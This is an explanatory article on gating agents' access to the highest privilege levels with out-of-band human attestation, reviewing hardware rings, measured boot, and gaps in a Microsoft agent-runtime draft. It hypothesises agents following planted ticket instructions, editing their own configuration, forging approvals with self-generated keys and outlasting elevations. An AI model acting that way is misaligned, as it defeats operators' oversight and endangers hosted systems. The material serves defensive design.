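# Keeping software agents out of the highest privilege levels with out-of-band attestation

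## Privilege levels, attestation and out-of-band channels

Out-of-band attestation protects the most powerful operations on a computer system. The system carries them out only after a person or device separate from the requesting software has confirmed the request over a channel the software does not control. The few operations that need this protection include reconfiguring a hypervisor (the program that divides one physical server among several virtual machines), replacing firmware, and editing the rules that bind an automated program. Whoever performs one of these operations gains control of everything else on the system, often including the logs that would show the change.

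The arrangement matters most for software agents, which are programs that choose and carry out actions by themselves. Today, most use a language model to choose. An agent may hold administrative credentials, and it may act on a mistaken plan or on instructions that an attacker has planted in something it reads. Designers disagree about how to restrict its access to the highest privilege level. Some want a human witness for every top-level operation. Others prefer separate hardware, or a runtime on the same machine that can supply evidence of its own code, and some would remove the top-level authority altogether.

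An agent might administer a few hundred servers, installing patches, restarting hosts and moving virtual machines without approval. It then asks to load a new hypervisor configuration that would let certain virtual machines use a network card directly instead of through the hypervisor, citing slow network traffic. The request may be sound, but a card with direct access to memory can read and write the memory of other virtual machines unless the same configuration also confines it. Those other virtual machines run the audit log and the agent's own runtime, the program that feeds the model its input and executes the actions it chooses.

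### Hardware rings

A privilege level is a set of rights that a machine attaches to running code. A machine needs at least two levels, and *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) shows how to provide them with a simple mechanism. One hardware register holds the range of memory that the current program may access, and one extra bit, the privileged state bit, determines whether a program may change that register. Only one program, the supervisor, runs with the bit on. A user program can turn the bit on only through an instruction that simultaneously transfers control to the supervisor at a predetermined entry point, so the user program never has the supervisor's privileges itself.

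Protection rings allow more than two privilege levels. Schroeder and Saltzer's 1972 paper, *A Hardware Architecture for Implementing Protection Rings*, describes the hardware they designed to support rings in Multics, a time-sharing system that MIT developed with Honeywell and, until 1969, Bell Telephone Laboratories. Multics had eight rings, numbered 0 to 7. Each ring has a subset of the rights of any lower-numbered ring, so ring 0 has the most rights and ring 7 the fewest. Every segment of memory has a descriptor containing numbers that specify which rings may read, write or execute the segment. The processor keeps the current ring number in a register and compares it with those numbers on each memory reference.

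Any procedure can move outward, to a higher-numbered ring, at any time, and can only lose rights by doing so. Moving inward gains rights, and the hardware allows it only through a jump to a gate, one of a list of approved entry points in the inner ring's code. The inner code then fully controls how the extra rights are used for the caller. An outer program can therefore request a privileged service without choosing which privileged instructions run. In access control more broadly, a gate is any mechanism that refuses a privileged operation until its conditions are met. The Multics gate is an early example whose only condition is that the caller enter at an approved point.

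Ring protection shields each ring from code in the rings outside it but gives it no defence against code in the rings inside it.

Later systems kept the principle but used fewer rings. x86 processors, which run most servers and personal computers, offer four hardware rings, but Windows and Linux use only ring 0 for the kernel (the core of the operating system) and ring 3 for applications. Windows uses two partly because some processors it once had to support had only two. If an application tries to run a privileged instruction in ring 3, it causes a fault and the kernel takes over. To make a legitimate request, the application uses a system call, the modern descendant of the Multics gate.

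### Levels beneath the kernel

Ring 0 is no longer the most privileged level. In 2005, Intel and AMD added hardware support for virtual machines, which introduced a second division of privilege. Buhren, Werling and Seifert (2019) explain in *Insecure Until Proven Updated* that the processor distinguishes a host mode from a less privileged guest mode, each with its own rings. A virtual machine's kernel runs in ring 0 of guest mode. The hypervisor runs in host mode, controls the virtual machine's memory and processor time, and can read everything in that memory. Engineers nickname the hypervisor's level "ring −1".

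System Management Mode, or "ring −2", is the next level down. x86 processors have had it since the early 1990s for jobs such as power control and shutting down an overheating machine. A special interrupt suspends all normal execution, and the processor runs a handler that the firmware installed at start-up. The handler is stored in an area of memory that the firmware is supposed to close to every other mode. The operating system cannot override or disable the interrupt, which has made the mode attractive to writers of rootkits (malicious programs built to stay hidden). Researchers demonstrated attacks of this kind at the Black Hat security conference in 2008 and 2015.

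There are also processors besides the main one. AMD's Platform Security Processor is a small core on the same chip. Buhren and colleagues report that it can access the main processor's memory, but the main processor cannot access its memory. Intel's Management Engine holds a similar position, and both are loosely called "ring −3". Most server boards also have a baseboard management controller (BMC), a small separate computer that can switch the server off, give a remote operator access to its console, or start it from a different disk image, whatever the main processor is doing.

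| Level | What runs there | Hold over the levels above |
|---|---|---|
| Ring 3 | Applications, including most agent runtimes | None |
| Ring 0 | Operating-system kernel | Maps each application's memory and decides when it runs |
| Host mode, "ring −1" | Hypervisor | Reads and changes the memory of whole virtual machines |
| System Management Mode, "ring −2" | Handler installed by firmware | Suspends kernel and hypervisor alike |
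| Management processors, "ring −3" | Manufacturer's firmware | Reach main memory from outside the main processor |

A lower layer can override a higher one for quite ordinary reasons. It ran earlier and chose what to load next, or it controls the memory in which the higher layer keeps its code and its decisions, or it can stop the higher layer in mid-instruction and resume it later. A kernel may apply its file permissions faultlessly, and a hypervisor can still change the "no" in memory to a "yes". The kernel has little chance of noticing, because most of what it knows about the machine reaches it through the layer below. (Trusted execution environments, processor-protected areas whose memory the host operating system and hypervisor cannot read or alter, are an attempt to break this order.)

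### Tops that software defines

The top privilege level of a system is the one whose holder can change the rules and mechanisms that bind every other level. Hardware rings do not determine who holds it. Saltzer and Schroeder illustrate the difficulty by asking whether there is any way a user named O'Hara could get at file X. Answering requires checking his permissions on the file, but also whether he can change those permissions, whether he can change who may change them, and so on up to the top level. A system can have several top levels, and three of them are not hardware rings.

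One privilege level is the administrator account of an operating system, called "root" on Linux. Its programs run in hardware ring 3, like those of other accounts, but the kernel grants them requests that it denies to other accounts. For example, they can load a module, which is new code that runs in ring 0. Unless the machine accepts only modules with an approved signature, the administrator account can take control of the kernel this way.

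In a cloud, the equivalent of the highest privilege level is the control plane, the set of services that operators use over the network to create machines, attach disks and assign permissions. Anyone whose credentials allow them to edit permissions can grant themselves the remaining rights. They can then copy a running server's disk and open it elsewhere without any processor in that server changing its privilege ring. The cloud provider's administrators have more privilege than any customer because the provider owns the hardware and supplies the hypervisor.

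The newest highest privilege level is the configuration of an agent runtime, which lists the tools a model may call, the permissions on each, the standing instructions, and the actions that need someone's approval. Some designers arrange these permissions in numbered levels and call them rings by analogy with processor rings, although only software enforces them. The processor runs the runtime, its permission checks and usually the tools it launches as ring 3 code, often under a single account. In Multics, a procedure in ring 4 could not write to a ring 0 segment with any instruction, because the hardware checked every access. An agent runtime's rings hold only while the runtime checks every action and the agent has no other way to reach the configuration. For example, an agent with a command line, working under the account that owns the configuration file, can edit the file directly.

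The agent in the fleet example reaches several of these highest privilege levels at once. Its code runs only in ring 3, but the right to configure hypervisors would give it control beneath the kernel of every virtual machine on the servers, including its own.

### What a gate has to satisfy

Engineers still judge such mechanisms by a standard from *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report to the United States Air Force. The Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and its panel focused on the threat of a malicious user who had legitimate access and could write programs. The report proposed a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every reference by any program to any other program, data or device against a list of what the user may do. An implementation must be tamper-proof, run on every access, and be small enough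 that its analysis and tests can be shown to be complete.

Anderson tested a contemporary system, Honeywell's GCOS III, against these requirements, and it failed all of them. The hardware confined a user's program to its own area of memory. But programs called the supervisor for input and output, and most of the supervisor ran with that confinement suspended, so memory accesses were not always checked. Treating the supervisor itself as the reference monitor would not have solved the problem, because it contained between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyze completely. Nor was the system tamperproof, since several teams had already broken into it.

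The report also concluded that any programs exempt from the checks become part of the security mechanism and must meet the same requirements. A maintenance script that can change a hypervisor without passing the gate is therefore part of the gate, whether or not anyone has reviewed it as such. By the same reasoning, a language model makes a poor reference monitor, because nobody can test its behaviour completely and outsiders can often supply part of its input.

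Anderson deliberately left some problems out of the concept, which assumes that the system can identify its users, that the equipment is physically secure, and that communications between user and system are properly protected. A gate that waits for a witness depends heavily on all three assumptions.

Two of the eight design principles that Saltzer and Schroeder set out three years later recur in arguments about witnesses. The first, complete mediation, means checking every access to every object for authority. They applied it not only to normal operation but also to initialisation, recovery, shutdown and maintenance. A server fleet is most exposed during these last four phases, because a gate on the usual configuration command doesn't cover a host that starts from a recovery image. Saltzer and Schroeder also wanted a foolproof way to identify the source of each request, and they distrusted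 shortcuts that remember the result of an earlier check, which would include relying on an approval from last week.

Separation of privilege means requiring two keys to unlock a mechanism, which makes it more robust than one that opens to either key. "The Protection of Information in Computer Systems" credits this observation to Roger Needham in 1973 and gives the examples of a bank's safe-deposit box and a nuclear weapon that fires only when two people give the correct command. Different programs, organisations or individuals can hold the keys, so that no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to open the lock. This protection fails if one party can get both keys, for example if an agent with one credential can read the file that stores the second. A quorum extends the idea to more people by requiring *k* of *n* named witnesses to agree.

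Saltzer and Schroeder offered their principles as warnings, not absolute rules, so a design that departs from one should be examined closely but is not necessarily flawed.

### Machine attestation

"Attestation" has two meanings in this field, which are easy to confuse. Machine attestation is signed evidence from a device about which code or configuration it is running. Witness attestation is a witness's authenticated statement that a particular operation may proceed.

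The common form of machine attestation starts with measured boot. A measurement is a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of a piece of code or configuration that changes if anything in the original changes. coreboot's *Measured Boot*, part of the manual for an open-source firmware, has the chain begin with a "Core Root of Trust for Measurement", the piece of code that takes the first measurement before it hands over control. Each component then measures the next one before starting it. U-Boot's *Measured Boot*, which documents a widely used boot loader, gives the three parts of each step: hash the component, extend the result into the TPM, and write the measurement to a log. The TPM, or Trusted Platform Module, is a security chip with a small set of platform configuration registers (PCRs). Software cannot write a value of its choice into a PCR. It can only extend the register, an operation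 for which the technical notes *TPM and Measured Boot* give the formula

`PCR_new = Hash(PCR_old || new_measurement)`

where the double bar means joining the two values end to end. The register starts from a fixed constant, commonly all zeros, and its final value depends on every measurement and on their order. Sun (2025), in the documentation for Arista's network switches, calls the result a hash chain. A malicious hypervisor that loads halfway through start-up finds its own fingerprint already in the register. It can add further measurements but cannot take that one out without a reboot, and at the reboot the measuring starts again.

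A remote server still has to learn the register value, and an attacker could send it an old value from before the compromise. GyroidOS's *Measured Boot and Attestation* describes the usual remedy. The server sends a fresh random number, called a nonce, and the TPM signs it together with the stored register value using a private key. The signed result, called a quote, is valid only for that challenge.

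The standard names for the parties come from *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (RFC 9334), published by the IETF, which writes the internet's technical standards. The attester produces evidence about itself. The verifier appraises the evidence against a policy and issues attestation results. The relying party uses those results to decide whether to deal with the attester. For example, a bank's system may refuse to transact with a machine whose state it does not know. Evidence can be complex, and it is unrealistic to expect every relying party to appraise it, according to a draft standard in the IETF's *Remote ATtestation ProcedureS (rats) Internet Drafts*, so a verifier usually does this. Besides fresh evidence, the verifier needs trusted endorsements and reference values from other parties. In the PC firmware arrangement described in TianoCore's *Understanding the Trusted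 Boot Chain Implementation* (2021), the whole platform is the attester, the manufacturer supplies the reference values in a manifest, and the verifier compares the log and the register values with that manifest.

In the fleet, each server would be an attester, and a central service would be the verifier. The relying party could be the scheduler that decides which servers may receive virtual machines.

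How much this reveals depends on what goes into the registers. Intel lists register 18 as holding the versions of the hypervisor and of tboot, a small program that starts it. On hosts that run VMware's ESXi hypervisor, however, register 18 covers only tboot, and the hypervisor's kernel goes into register 20. A verifier that watched only register 18 would therefore miss a changed ESXi kernel. Because these values identify the software's version and not its configuration, the agent's new file could take effect without changing any of them, unless somebody had arranged to measure the file as well. Measured boot also covers only the state at start-up, so it may not show a later change to a running hypervisor.

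Attestation also depends on where its reference values come from. NVIDIA's *Measured Boot Attestation* describes a host management tool that uses "trust on first use". Operators assume that a machine is clean when they first encounter it, and its first measurements become the "golden values" for later comparison. If the machine was already compromised, the verifier will keep accepting it. The tool attests a host when it joins the fleet and again after a tenant gives it up, but not in between.

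All other attestation evidence depends on the root of trust, a component that everyone assumes works correctly. Buhren and colleagues analysed the firmware of AMD's security processor and used flaws in it to extract the private keys the processor uses for attestation. AMD had already fixed the flaws, but Epyc processors of that generation still accepted older signed firmware, so an attacker could restore the flaws by installing it. One extracted key was also enough to attack other machines, even those without the flaws. A cloud provider with such a key could impersonate a protected server, and the customer's verifier would accept the signatures.

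### Witness attestation

Machine attestation can establish that a host is running the expected hypervisor and, with more work, that the host has loaded a file with a certain hash. Even perfect attestation would not show whether the file ought to be there, so it would not be enough to decide the agent's request.

Saltzer and Schroeder called the missing piece a "prescript", though the term never caught on. It is a rule that someone must follow before gaining access, meant to make room for human judgment about whether the access is needed. A person who looks at the agent's request can find out things that aren't in a register, such as whether the network really is slow, whether anyone asked for the change, whether it could wait until the weekend, and whether a smaller change would do. The person's statement also records who made the decision, so that somebody is accountable for it.

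A gate can act on such a statement only if it is specific, as in "This file, with this hash, on these forty hosts, before six o'clock, once." That is an attestation, whereas "The agent may configure hypervisors" grants standing authority. The attestation yields an elevation, which is a granted, time-limited rise to a higher privilege level. (Gaining authority that nobody granted is privilege escalation.) The hash connects the two senses of attestation because a verifier can later compare the file that a host measured with the file that the witness approved.

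A witness can be a separate device, instead of a person, that checks a request against fixed rules and signs its answer. The device will be quicker and more consistent than a tired engineer working at night, but its judgment is limited to what people wrote into the rules beforehand.

### Out-of-band channels

A witness's statement is only as trustworthy as the channel that carries it. A channel is out-of-band if the requesting software cannot read it, write to it or imitate it. An agent that can read the channel can see a one-time approval code and enter the code itself. An agent that can write to the channel can change the description on the witness's screen, or turn a refusal into consent on its way back. An agent can imitate the channel without access to it if it can produce a message that the gate will mistake for the witness's.

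Whether a channel counts as out-of-band depends on what the software can control, not on how the channel is wired. Approval by e-mail fails the test if the agent administers the mail system, a prompt on an engineer's phone fails if the agent can register a new phone, and a dedicated management network fails if the agent configures its switches. A channel can pass even if it runs through hostile software. Buhren and colleagues describe how a customer sets up an encrypted and authenticated connection with AMD's security processor, although every message passes through the hypervisor, which the customer distrusts. As long as the keys stay secret, the hypervisor can neither read nor forge the messages.

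The definition of an out-of-band channel still allows the requesting software to discard messages or block the channel, so a gate must treat silence as refusal. This follows Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults, under which access is denied unless explicitly permitted.

In one possible design for a fleet with such a gate, no server accepts a new hypervisor configuration without a signature from a key held in a small service outside the fleet. When the agent submits its file, the service sends the text of the change, the hash and the list of hosts to the engineer on call, on a device that the agent does not manage and cannot enrol. The engineer reads the change and signs or declines. If the engineer signs, the servers load the file and restart, and a verifier compares their measurements with the approved hash. The agent keeps the credentials for its ordinary work, including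 the passwords to the servers' BMCs, which it uses to restart hosts that have stopped responding.

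## A human witness for every top-level operation

At the fleet's gate, an agent that has run the servers for a year without a mistake needs the engineer's signature just as much as one that started yesterday. A good record can sensibly earn an agent more freedom at lower privilege levels. The argument against doing the same at the top level is that a good record shows very little about a top-level operation.

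Operators can recover from an ordinary mistake, such as a bad patch, because they still have the log, the backups and a working supervisor program. They can repair the server and give the agent less freedom next time. A mistake at the top level can remove all three at once. It may also change the program that keeps the agent's record, so that nobody can count the mistake against the agent. Operators then can't withdraw the trust the agent has earned, and that trust is no longer a safeguard.

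An agent's record also covers only its behavior before its latest input. If an attacker plants instructions in a support ticket, the agent's record will still look good while it follows them. Agreement among several agents adds little assurance if they all run the same model and read the same ticket. Attackers can fool an engineer too, but they have to reach the engineer separately, and text that fools a language model may look absurd to a person.

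A rule without exceptions is easier to verify, which matters because Anderson required a reference monitor to be small enough to analyze completely. A reviewer can confirm from a few lines of code that a program refuses every top-level request from every agent. If the program admitted agents with a score above 0.99, the reviewer would also have to examine everything used to compute the score.

Microsoft's *Agent Hypervisor Execution Control* (2026), a draft specification (version 1.0, 17 May), turns this position into rules. No agent may perform a top-level action, "regardless of trust score", unless a human site reliability engineer (SRE) attests. SREs keep live services running, and the draft calls this role the "SRE Witness". The Agent Hypervisor is part of a toolkit that Microsoft (2026) released as open source in April. It supervises agents and allows or blocks their actions. Unlike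 a conventional hypervisor, it does not divide a server among virtual machines.

### Four runtime rings

Microsoft defines four agent-runtime rings, numbered like hardware rings with the most privileged at 0.

| Runtime ring | Actions | Network | Files | Starts other programs | Tools at once | Requests per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, Root | Configuration of the Agent Hypervisor, penalties | Yes | Unrestricted | Yes | 32 | 100 |
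| 1, Privileged | Irreversible | Yes | Unrestricted | Yes | 16 | 50 |
| 2, Standard | Reversible | Listed destinations | Own directories and granted paths | Yes | 8 | 20 |
| 3, Sandbox | Read-only | No | None | No | 2 | 5 |

An implementer may change the resource limits, which are defaults. The ban on agents in runtime Ring 0 is compulsory.

Penalties lower an agent's standing after a violation. They belong at the top because an agent that could impose or cancel them would control the scores that decide every other agent's ring. Otherwise, runtime Rings 0 and 1 differ very little in resources. What separates them is the list of permitted actions, so the whole scheme relies on the Agent Hypervisor classifying each action correctly. (Unrestricted file access in runtime Ring 1 may also give an agent a way to the configuration that avoids the gate.)

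An agent's ring depends on its effective score, a number between 0 and 1 that combines its reputation with factors in its environment. An agent scoring above 0.95 enters runtime Ring 1 if it also has consensus. A score above 0.60 is enough for Ring 2, even without consensus, and the remaining agents stay in Ring 3, where unknown agents start. No score leads to Ring 0. Consensus is a yes-or-no input, and the draft has no rule about whose agreement counts, so an implementer could count the votes of other agents.

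The draft does not establish that the score is a probability. Even if 0.97 meant a 97 per cent chance of handling a request correctly, about one top-level change in thirty-three would go wrong, which is a poor rate when such a change can expose every virtual machine on a host.

*Use four execution rings instead of RBAC for runtime privilege* (2026), a short Microsoft design record, explains why the company chose rings over role-based access control (RBAC), which attaches permissions to roles such as "database administrator". Microsoft kept RBAC for human administrators but judged that fixed roles could not express how risky an action is at the time, whether it is reversible, or how trust in an agent declines. The drawback is that four rings are coarse, so approval workflows have to supply the detail. A witness's decision is one such detail, since no ring can express permission to load one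 file on forty hosts before six o'clock.

### From request to refusal

Every action that an agent can request has a descriptor. It contains the action's name, the address of the service that performs it and, where there is one, the address of the service that undoes it. Three other fields decide which ring the action requires: whether it is administrative, whether it only reads data, and whether its effects are fully, partly or not at all reversible. Microsoft fixes the order in which the Agent Hypervisor tests them:

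```
administrative                       -> Ring 0
irreversible, and not read-only      -> Ring 1
read-only                            -> Ring 3
anything else                        -> Ring 2
```

The administrative flag overrides the others, so even an administrative action that only reads a setting requires runtime Ring 0, and therefore an engineer. Partly reversible actions fall into Ring 2 with fully reversible ones, and an agent scoring 0.61 may perform both. The draft's default risk weights are nevertheless 0.65 for partly reversible actions and 0.2 for fully reversible ones.

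The Agent Hypervisor's access check first refuses any action that requires runtime Ring 0, regardless of the agent's own ring. For other actions, it compares the agent's ring with the ring the action requires, and grants the action unless the agent has too little privilege.

Suppose the fleet agent has consensus and a score of 0.97, which puts it in runtime Ring 1, the highest ring an agent can reach. It submits its new hypervisor configuration, an action the operator has flagged as administrative. The action requires Ring 0, so the check ends at its first step and returns a result in which `allowed` is false and `requires_sre_witness` is true, along with the agent's ring, its score and a written reason. A score of 1.0 would not change the result. The agent would be refused even if a software bug had placed it in runtime Ring 0, because the refusal doesn't depend on the agent's ring.

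If the agent instead requests elevation to runtime Ring 0, the request fails with the reason `ring_0_forbidden`, again regardless of the score.

Microsoft's *Execution Sandboxing*, a tutorial for the toolkit, describes a breach detector that grades such attempts by the number of rings between the agent and the action. A gap of one ring produces a warning, the mildest grade, and a gap of three is critical, the most severe. The fleet agent is one ring from the top, so its attempt at the most powerful operations produces only a warning, while the same attempt by a new agent in the sandbox would be graded critical.

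Refusing an operation beforehand is especially important because the remedies afterwards are weak. Microsoft provides a kill switch, but a kill can end with `terminated` set to false, for example if the agent's shutdown routine does not respond within five seconds. The reference implementation can also mark an agent as quarantined but does not yet enforce the quarantine, as Microsoft acknowledges in the draft.

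### One flag in the descriptor

The refusal depends on a single true-or-false field. If the operator had left the administrative flag off, the same file from the same agent would have gone through without an engineer:

| Administrative | Other labels | Required runtime ring | Result for the fleet agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Any | 0 | Refused until an engineer attests |
| No | Irreversible | 1 | Granted |
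| No | Fully or partly reversible | 2 | Granted |
| No | Read-only | 3 | Granted |

Only the last of these labels would be plainly false. Microsoft reserves runtime Ring 0 for configuring the Agent Hypervisor itself. The hypervisor on the fleet's servers is a different program, so a developer could honestly leave the flag off. The developer could also call the change fully reversible because restoring the old file takes a minute, but that does nothing about the data the network card has meanwhile read from other virtual machines.

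The draft's validation rules would not catch the error. They limit an action's name to 256 characters and the period for undoing it to one day, but no rule compares the labels with what the action does. The classifier in Microsoft's tutorial sorts actions by identifier, putting `file.read` in runtime Ring 3 and `deploy.k8s`, a software deployment, in Ring 1. A single line of code can override the classifier and move a custom action to Ring 2. Running that line should also require a human witness, because whoever can run it can decide which requests reach an engineer.

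An operator can make mislabelling less dangerous by treating every action as administrative until someone has reviewed its descriptor. This follows the principle of fail-safe defaults, but it would send engineers many unnecessary requests, and they would soon want to clear the administrative flag from frequent actions. Requiring a witness even for read-only administration already creates some of that pressure.

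Grading the witness requirement by risk might reduce the burden on witnesses. Zagarella (2026), in *Pre-Action Risk-Graded Assurance for Agent Interactions*, observes that current governance mostly permits or blocks an action when it is attempted, and proposes an interface for stating beforehand how much assurance the action requires. At the top level, an operator could require one engineer for reading a setting and two for a new hypervisor configuration, while still disregarding the agent's own score.

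### Elevation to runtime Ring 1

An agent in runtime Ring 2 that needs to do something irreversible may apply for temporary elevation to Ring 1, which is still below the top level. Microsoft requires a trust score of at least 0.85 and an attestation from a sponsor, and the application must give a reason and a duration. The duration defaults to 300 seconds, and the Agent Hypervisor caps it at 3,600 seconds. An agent may hold only one elevation in a session. In the draft's example, an agent with a score of 0.60 applies and is refused with `insufficient_trust`.

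Developers cannot try this out with the public package. According to its overview page, Microsoft's *Agent Hypervisor*, the public preview denies every request for elevation, which works only in an Enterprise Edition.

The sponsor may be another agent. The draft does not define the role, but the overview page describes high-trust agents that stake their reputation on less trusted ones. In its diagram, a sponsor with a score of 0.92 vouches for an agent with a score of 0.45, which then gains runtime Ring 2. If the second agent breaks the rules, both lose standing. This penalty deters a person, who will remember it at the next request, but it changes an agent's conduct only if that conduct depends on the score. A code sample on the same page has "signed-by-sre" as the attestation, so Microsoft may have human sponsors in mind for some deployments, but only runtime Ring 0 requires a human.

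Three trust thresholds apply to runtime Ring 1, and they are hard to reconcile. An agent needs a score above 0.95 to hold the ring permanently and at least 0.85 to receive it for a limited time. That difference makes sense because a few minutes of access with a sponsor's backing carry less risk than permanent membership. But Microsoft also lists a threshold of 0.70 for access to Ring 1 through the "ring enforcer", the component that performs the access check. That check compares rings, and the score doesn't affect the result. A developer who relied on the 0.70 figure might let an agent scoring 0.72 take irreversible actions, although the example in Microsoft's tutorial blocks an agent with that score.

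The thresholds also conflict when an agent with a score of 0.88, enough for runtime Ring 2, gains a temporary elevation. Implementers must compare an agent's current ring with the ring its score earns, and should demote the agent if its current ring is more privileged. The draft has no rule on whether the "current ring" includes a temporary elevation. If it does, the next comparison will mark the agent for demotion even though the elevation was proper.

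A five-minute elevation may last longer than five minutes. Each grant has an expiry time, but the Agent Hypervisor revokes expired grants when another program calls a function named `tick()`. The draft requires periodic calls but doesn't specify how often. If a scheduler crashes and the calls stop, an implementation that relies on them alone will leave the agent in runtime Ring 1 indefinitely. This conflicts with the draft's principle that every failed check must end in denial. Comparing the expiry time with the clock on each access would fix the problem.

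Agents can also create other agents to do part of their work. A child agent may not have more privilege than its parent's effective ring allows, but that ring includes temporary elevations. A parent could therefore register a child in runtime Ring 1 during the last seconds of its own elevation, and the draft has no rule that lowers the child's privilege when the elevation ends.

All these faults can leave an agent in runtime Ring 1 wrongly or for too long, but none can give it access to Ring 0, because that access does not depend on any score, sponsor, timer or parent. This is the best practical argument for closing the top level to agents completely.

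### Authenticating the engineer

Microsoft's draft gives exact rules for refusing an agent but none for accepting an engineer's consent. It defines the SRE Witness in one line, as a human engineer who must attest operations in runtime Ring 0. The attestation must come through an "out-of-band mechanism", which the draft doesn't define. The details would belong in Microsoft's *Agent SRE Governance* (2025), the companion specification for reliability engineering, but it mentions the witness only in a table of related documents.

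A developer could therefore satisfy the draft without building any route for the engineer. The conformance requirements include the refusals, and the required tests cover approved and denied elevations but not attestation by a witness. *Microsoft Agent Governance Toolkit*, a summary on a documentation site, lists 80 conformance tests for this specification, but a product could pass tests of the required kinds without a working witness. A supervisor that always refuses keeps agents out, but its operators will still need to change the configuration occasionally, and they will do it by a path the supervisor does not control.

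If a developer does build the route, the gate has to verify that an engineer answered. In the elevation request in Microsoft's tutorial, the agent itself supplies the attestation, as the text "signed-approval-token-from-sre". An attestation supplied by the agent can still be trustworthy if it has a signature that the agent cannot forge. But the draft lists a missing attestation as a reason for denying an elevation and doesn't list a false one, so an implementation that accepted any text would comply. If a developer reused that code for the witness, the agent could write its own approval.

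*Agent SRE Governance* has a better option, a format for signing files that Microsoft calls a signature bundle. The bundle contains a signature, the file's hash, a timestamp and the public key that checks the signature. The specification's worked example is unsafe to adapt as written because the program verifies the signature with the key from the bundle itself, which proves only that whoever supplied the key also signed the file. The agent could generate a new key, sign its own configuration and pass. A gate has to take the engineer's public key from a list that the agent cannot edit.

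Older guidance on confirming a person's identity over a second channel appears in SP 800-63B, part of the *Digital Identity Guidelines* that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) revised in 2025. The document defines an out-of-band authenticator as a physical device that the system can address individually and that communicates over a channel separate from the login session. The person either reads a code on the device and types it into the session, or reads a code in the session and enters it on the device. Each code works once, and an attempt expires after ten minutes. E-mail does not qualify, because access to a mailbox does not prove possession of a particular device. NIST has also withdrawn an older method in which the person compared two codes and pressed a button to approve, because people may press the button without comparing the codes.

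NIST designed its procedure for a different threat, so a designer cannot copy it unchanged. During a normal login, the session belongs to the person logging in, and the danger is an impostor elsewhere. In the fleet, the session belongs to the agent, so if the engineer types a code into it, the agent obtains the code and may be able to use it for a different request. The engineer's answer should therefore go straight to the gate over the second channel. NIST also accepts two channels that end on the same device, provided the device does not leak information between them. An engineer's laptop would fail that condition if the fleet agent installs the laptop's patches.

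### What the engineer signs

Authentication establishes who is answering, but a gate must also establish what the engineer has agreed to. Microsoft has the witness attest "Ring 0 operations" but provides no format for naming the operation, its targets or a time limit. The 3,600-second limit does not apply here because it covers elevations, and there are no elevations to runtime Ring 0.

The signature bundle includes the file's hash, so it would tie the engineer's approval to one exact configuration, and the agent could not swap in another. But the bundle has no fields to name the forty hosts, set an expiry or limit the approval to a single use. The agent could present it again months later, after the hypervisor's maker has found a flaw in that configuration, or present it to hosts that the engineer never considered.

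To prevent this, the engineer's signature has to cover every term of the approval, including its deadline, and a nonce that the gate issued for this request and will accept only once. Even then, the screen may have shown the engineer a false description of the change. Requests also need a deadline. In Microsoft's Customer Lockbox, where Azure customers approve or refuse a support engineer's access to their data, an unanswered request lapses after four days.

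The record of the decision also needs a field for the witness. Microsoft requires a log in which each entry contains the hash of the previous one, with fields for the agent, the action and the time, but none for the witness. An investigator could learn from a standard entry that the configuration had changed, but not which engineer had agreed to it.

### One engineer or two

The draft calls for one engineer, while older controls on human administrators often require two people, in keeping with Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of separation of privilege.

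NIST's catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, covers this as dual authorization, AC-3(2). An organisation selects privileged commands or other actions and blocks each one until two authorized people approve it. A related control, CM-5(4), applies the same rule to changes in selected system components, and both people should have the expertise to judge whether a change correctly implements the approved plan. NIST recommends that organisations consider rotating the duty to make collusion harder, and cautions them about dual authorization where public safety may need an immediate response. Neither control is in NIST's baselines, even the one for high-impact systems, so organisations decide for themselves whether to add them.

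Counting the agent as one of the two would be a mistake, because an engineer who writes its instructions can have it request anything. If that engineer is also the witness on call, one person controls both the request and the approval, even though two parties appear to have agreed. An operator with a single witness can reduce this risk by barring whoever gave the agent its task from approving the resulting request, but Microsoft's draft does not include this rule.

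*AIGA* (2026), a proposal for governing agents submitted to the IETF as an Internet-Draft, assigns high-risk decisions to a larger group, a human review board that decides by quorum. For agents in its low and medium risk tiers, it lists asynchronous approvals of five seconds and one second. Only software could give a considered answer that fast, so human judgment is concentrated on the high-risk decisions, as it is in Microsoft's design.

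### Who carries out the change

After the engineer signs, something has to load the file, but Microsoft's documents are inconsistent about what does. A diagram on Microsoft's overview page has an arrow from runtime Ring 1 to Ring 0 labeled "SRE Witness approval", and a second arrow back for when trust drops or time runs out. In that diagram, the engineer promotes the agent, which then makes the change itself. The draft specification does not allow that promotion, at least through the standard interface, and does not name anyone else to load the file.

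Promoting the agent would undo most of the benefit of a precise approval. The engineer has approved loading one file on forty hosts, but the agent would have every runtime Ring 0 privilege until the promotion ended, including unrestricted file access and up to 32 tools at once. An agent following an attacker's instructions could load the approved file in the first second and spend the remaining time on operations the engineer hasn't approved.

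The engineer could make the change by hand, which keeps the agent out of the top level. In practice, though, a busy engineer will probably paste in a command that the agent wrote and run it with their own credentials, and a person who types commands on forty hosts will sometimes get one wrong.

A third arrangement, used at Google, is a proxy for human administrators who need to run powerful commands. *Building Secure and Reliable Systems* (Adkins, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) describes how it works. An administrator sends the command to the proxy instead of running it directly on production systems. The proxy checks a written policy on who may run the command, waits for approval from a second group if the policy requires it, then runs the command and logs the result. Google calls the approval step multi-party authorization. The proxy was partly meant to stop people from changing production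 systems by hand, because manual changes cause outages. Engineers still use their judgment about which commands to run, but the proxy avoids typing errors.

Adkins and colleagues add two cautions that also apply to agents. Approvers need enough context to make an informed decision, or they will approve out of habit. And if all employees use the same kind of centrally managed workstation, an attacker who compromises those workstations controls both the requester and the approver. For sensitive operations, Google therefore requires a further authorization from a different platform, such as a phone.

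*Architecture*, part of a protocol for governing agents from the banking standards body BIAN, formally separates approval from execution. Human approvals belong to a decision domain, which produces the documents that must exist before execution. A separate domain, with its own interface and authorization, handles execution.

In the fleet, the small service that already holds the signing key could do the proxy's job. After the engineer signs, the service would check the signature, deadline and hash, send that file to those forty hosts, and tell the agent only that the change is complete.

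The service would then hold permanent top-level authority over the fleet. Anyone who could edit its list of engineers would hold the same authority, since adding a name creates a new witness. The list has to be protected by the same gate as the hypervisor configuration, and any change to it should require the signature of an engineer already on it.

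## A witness in separate hardware

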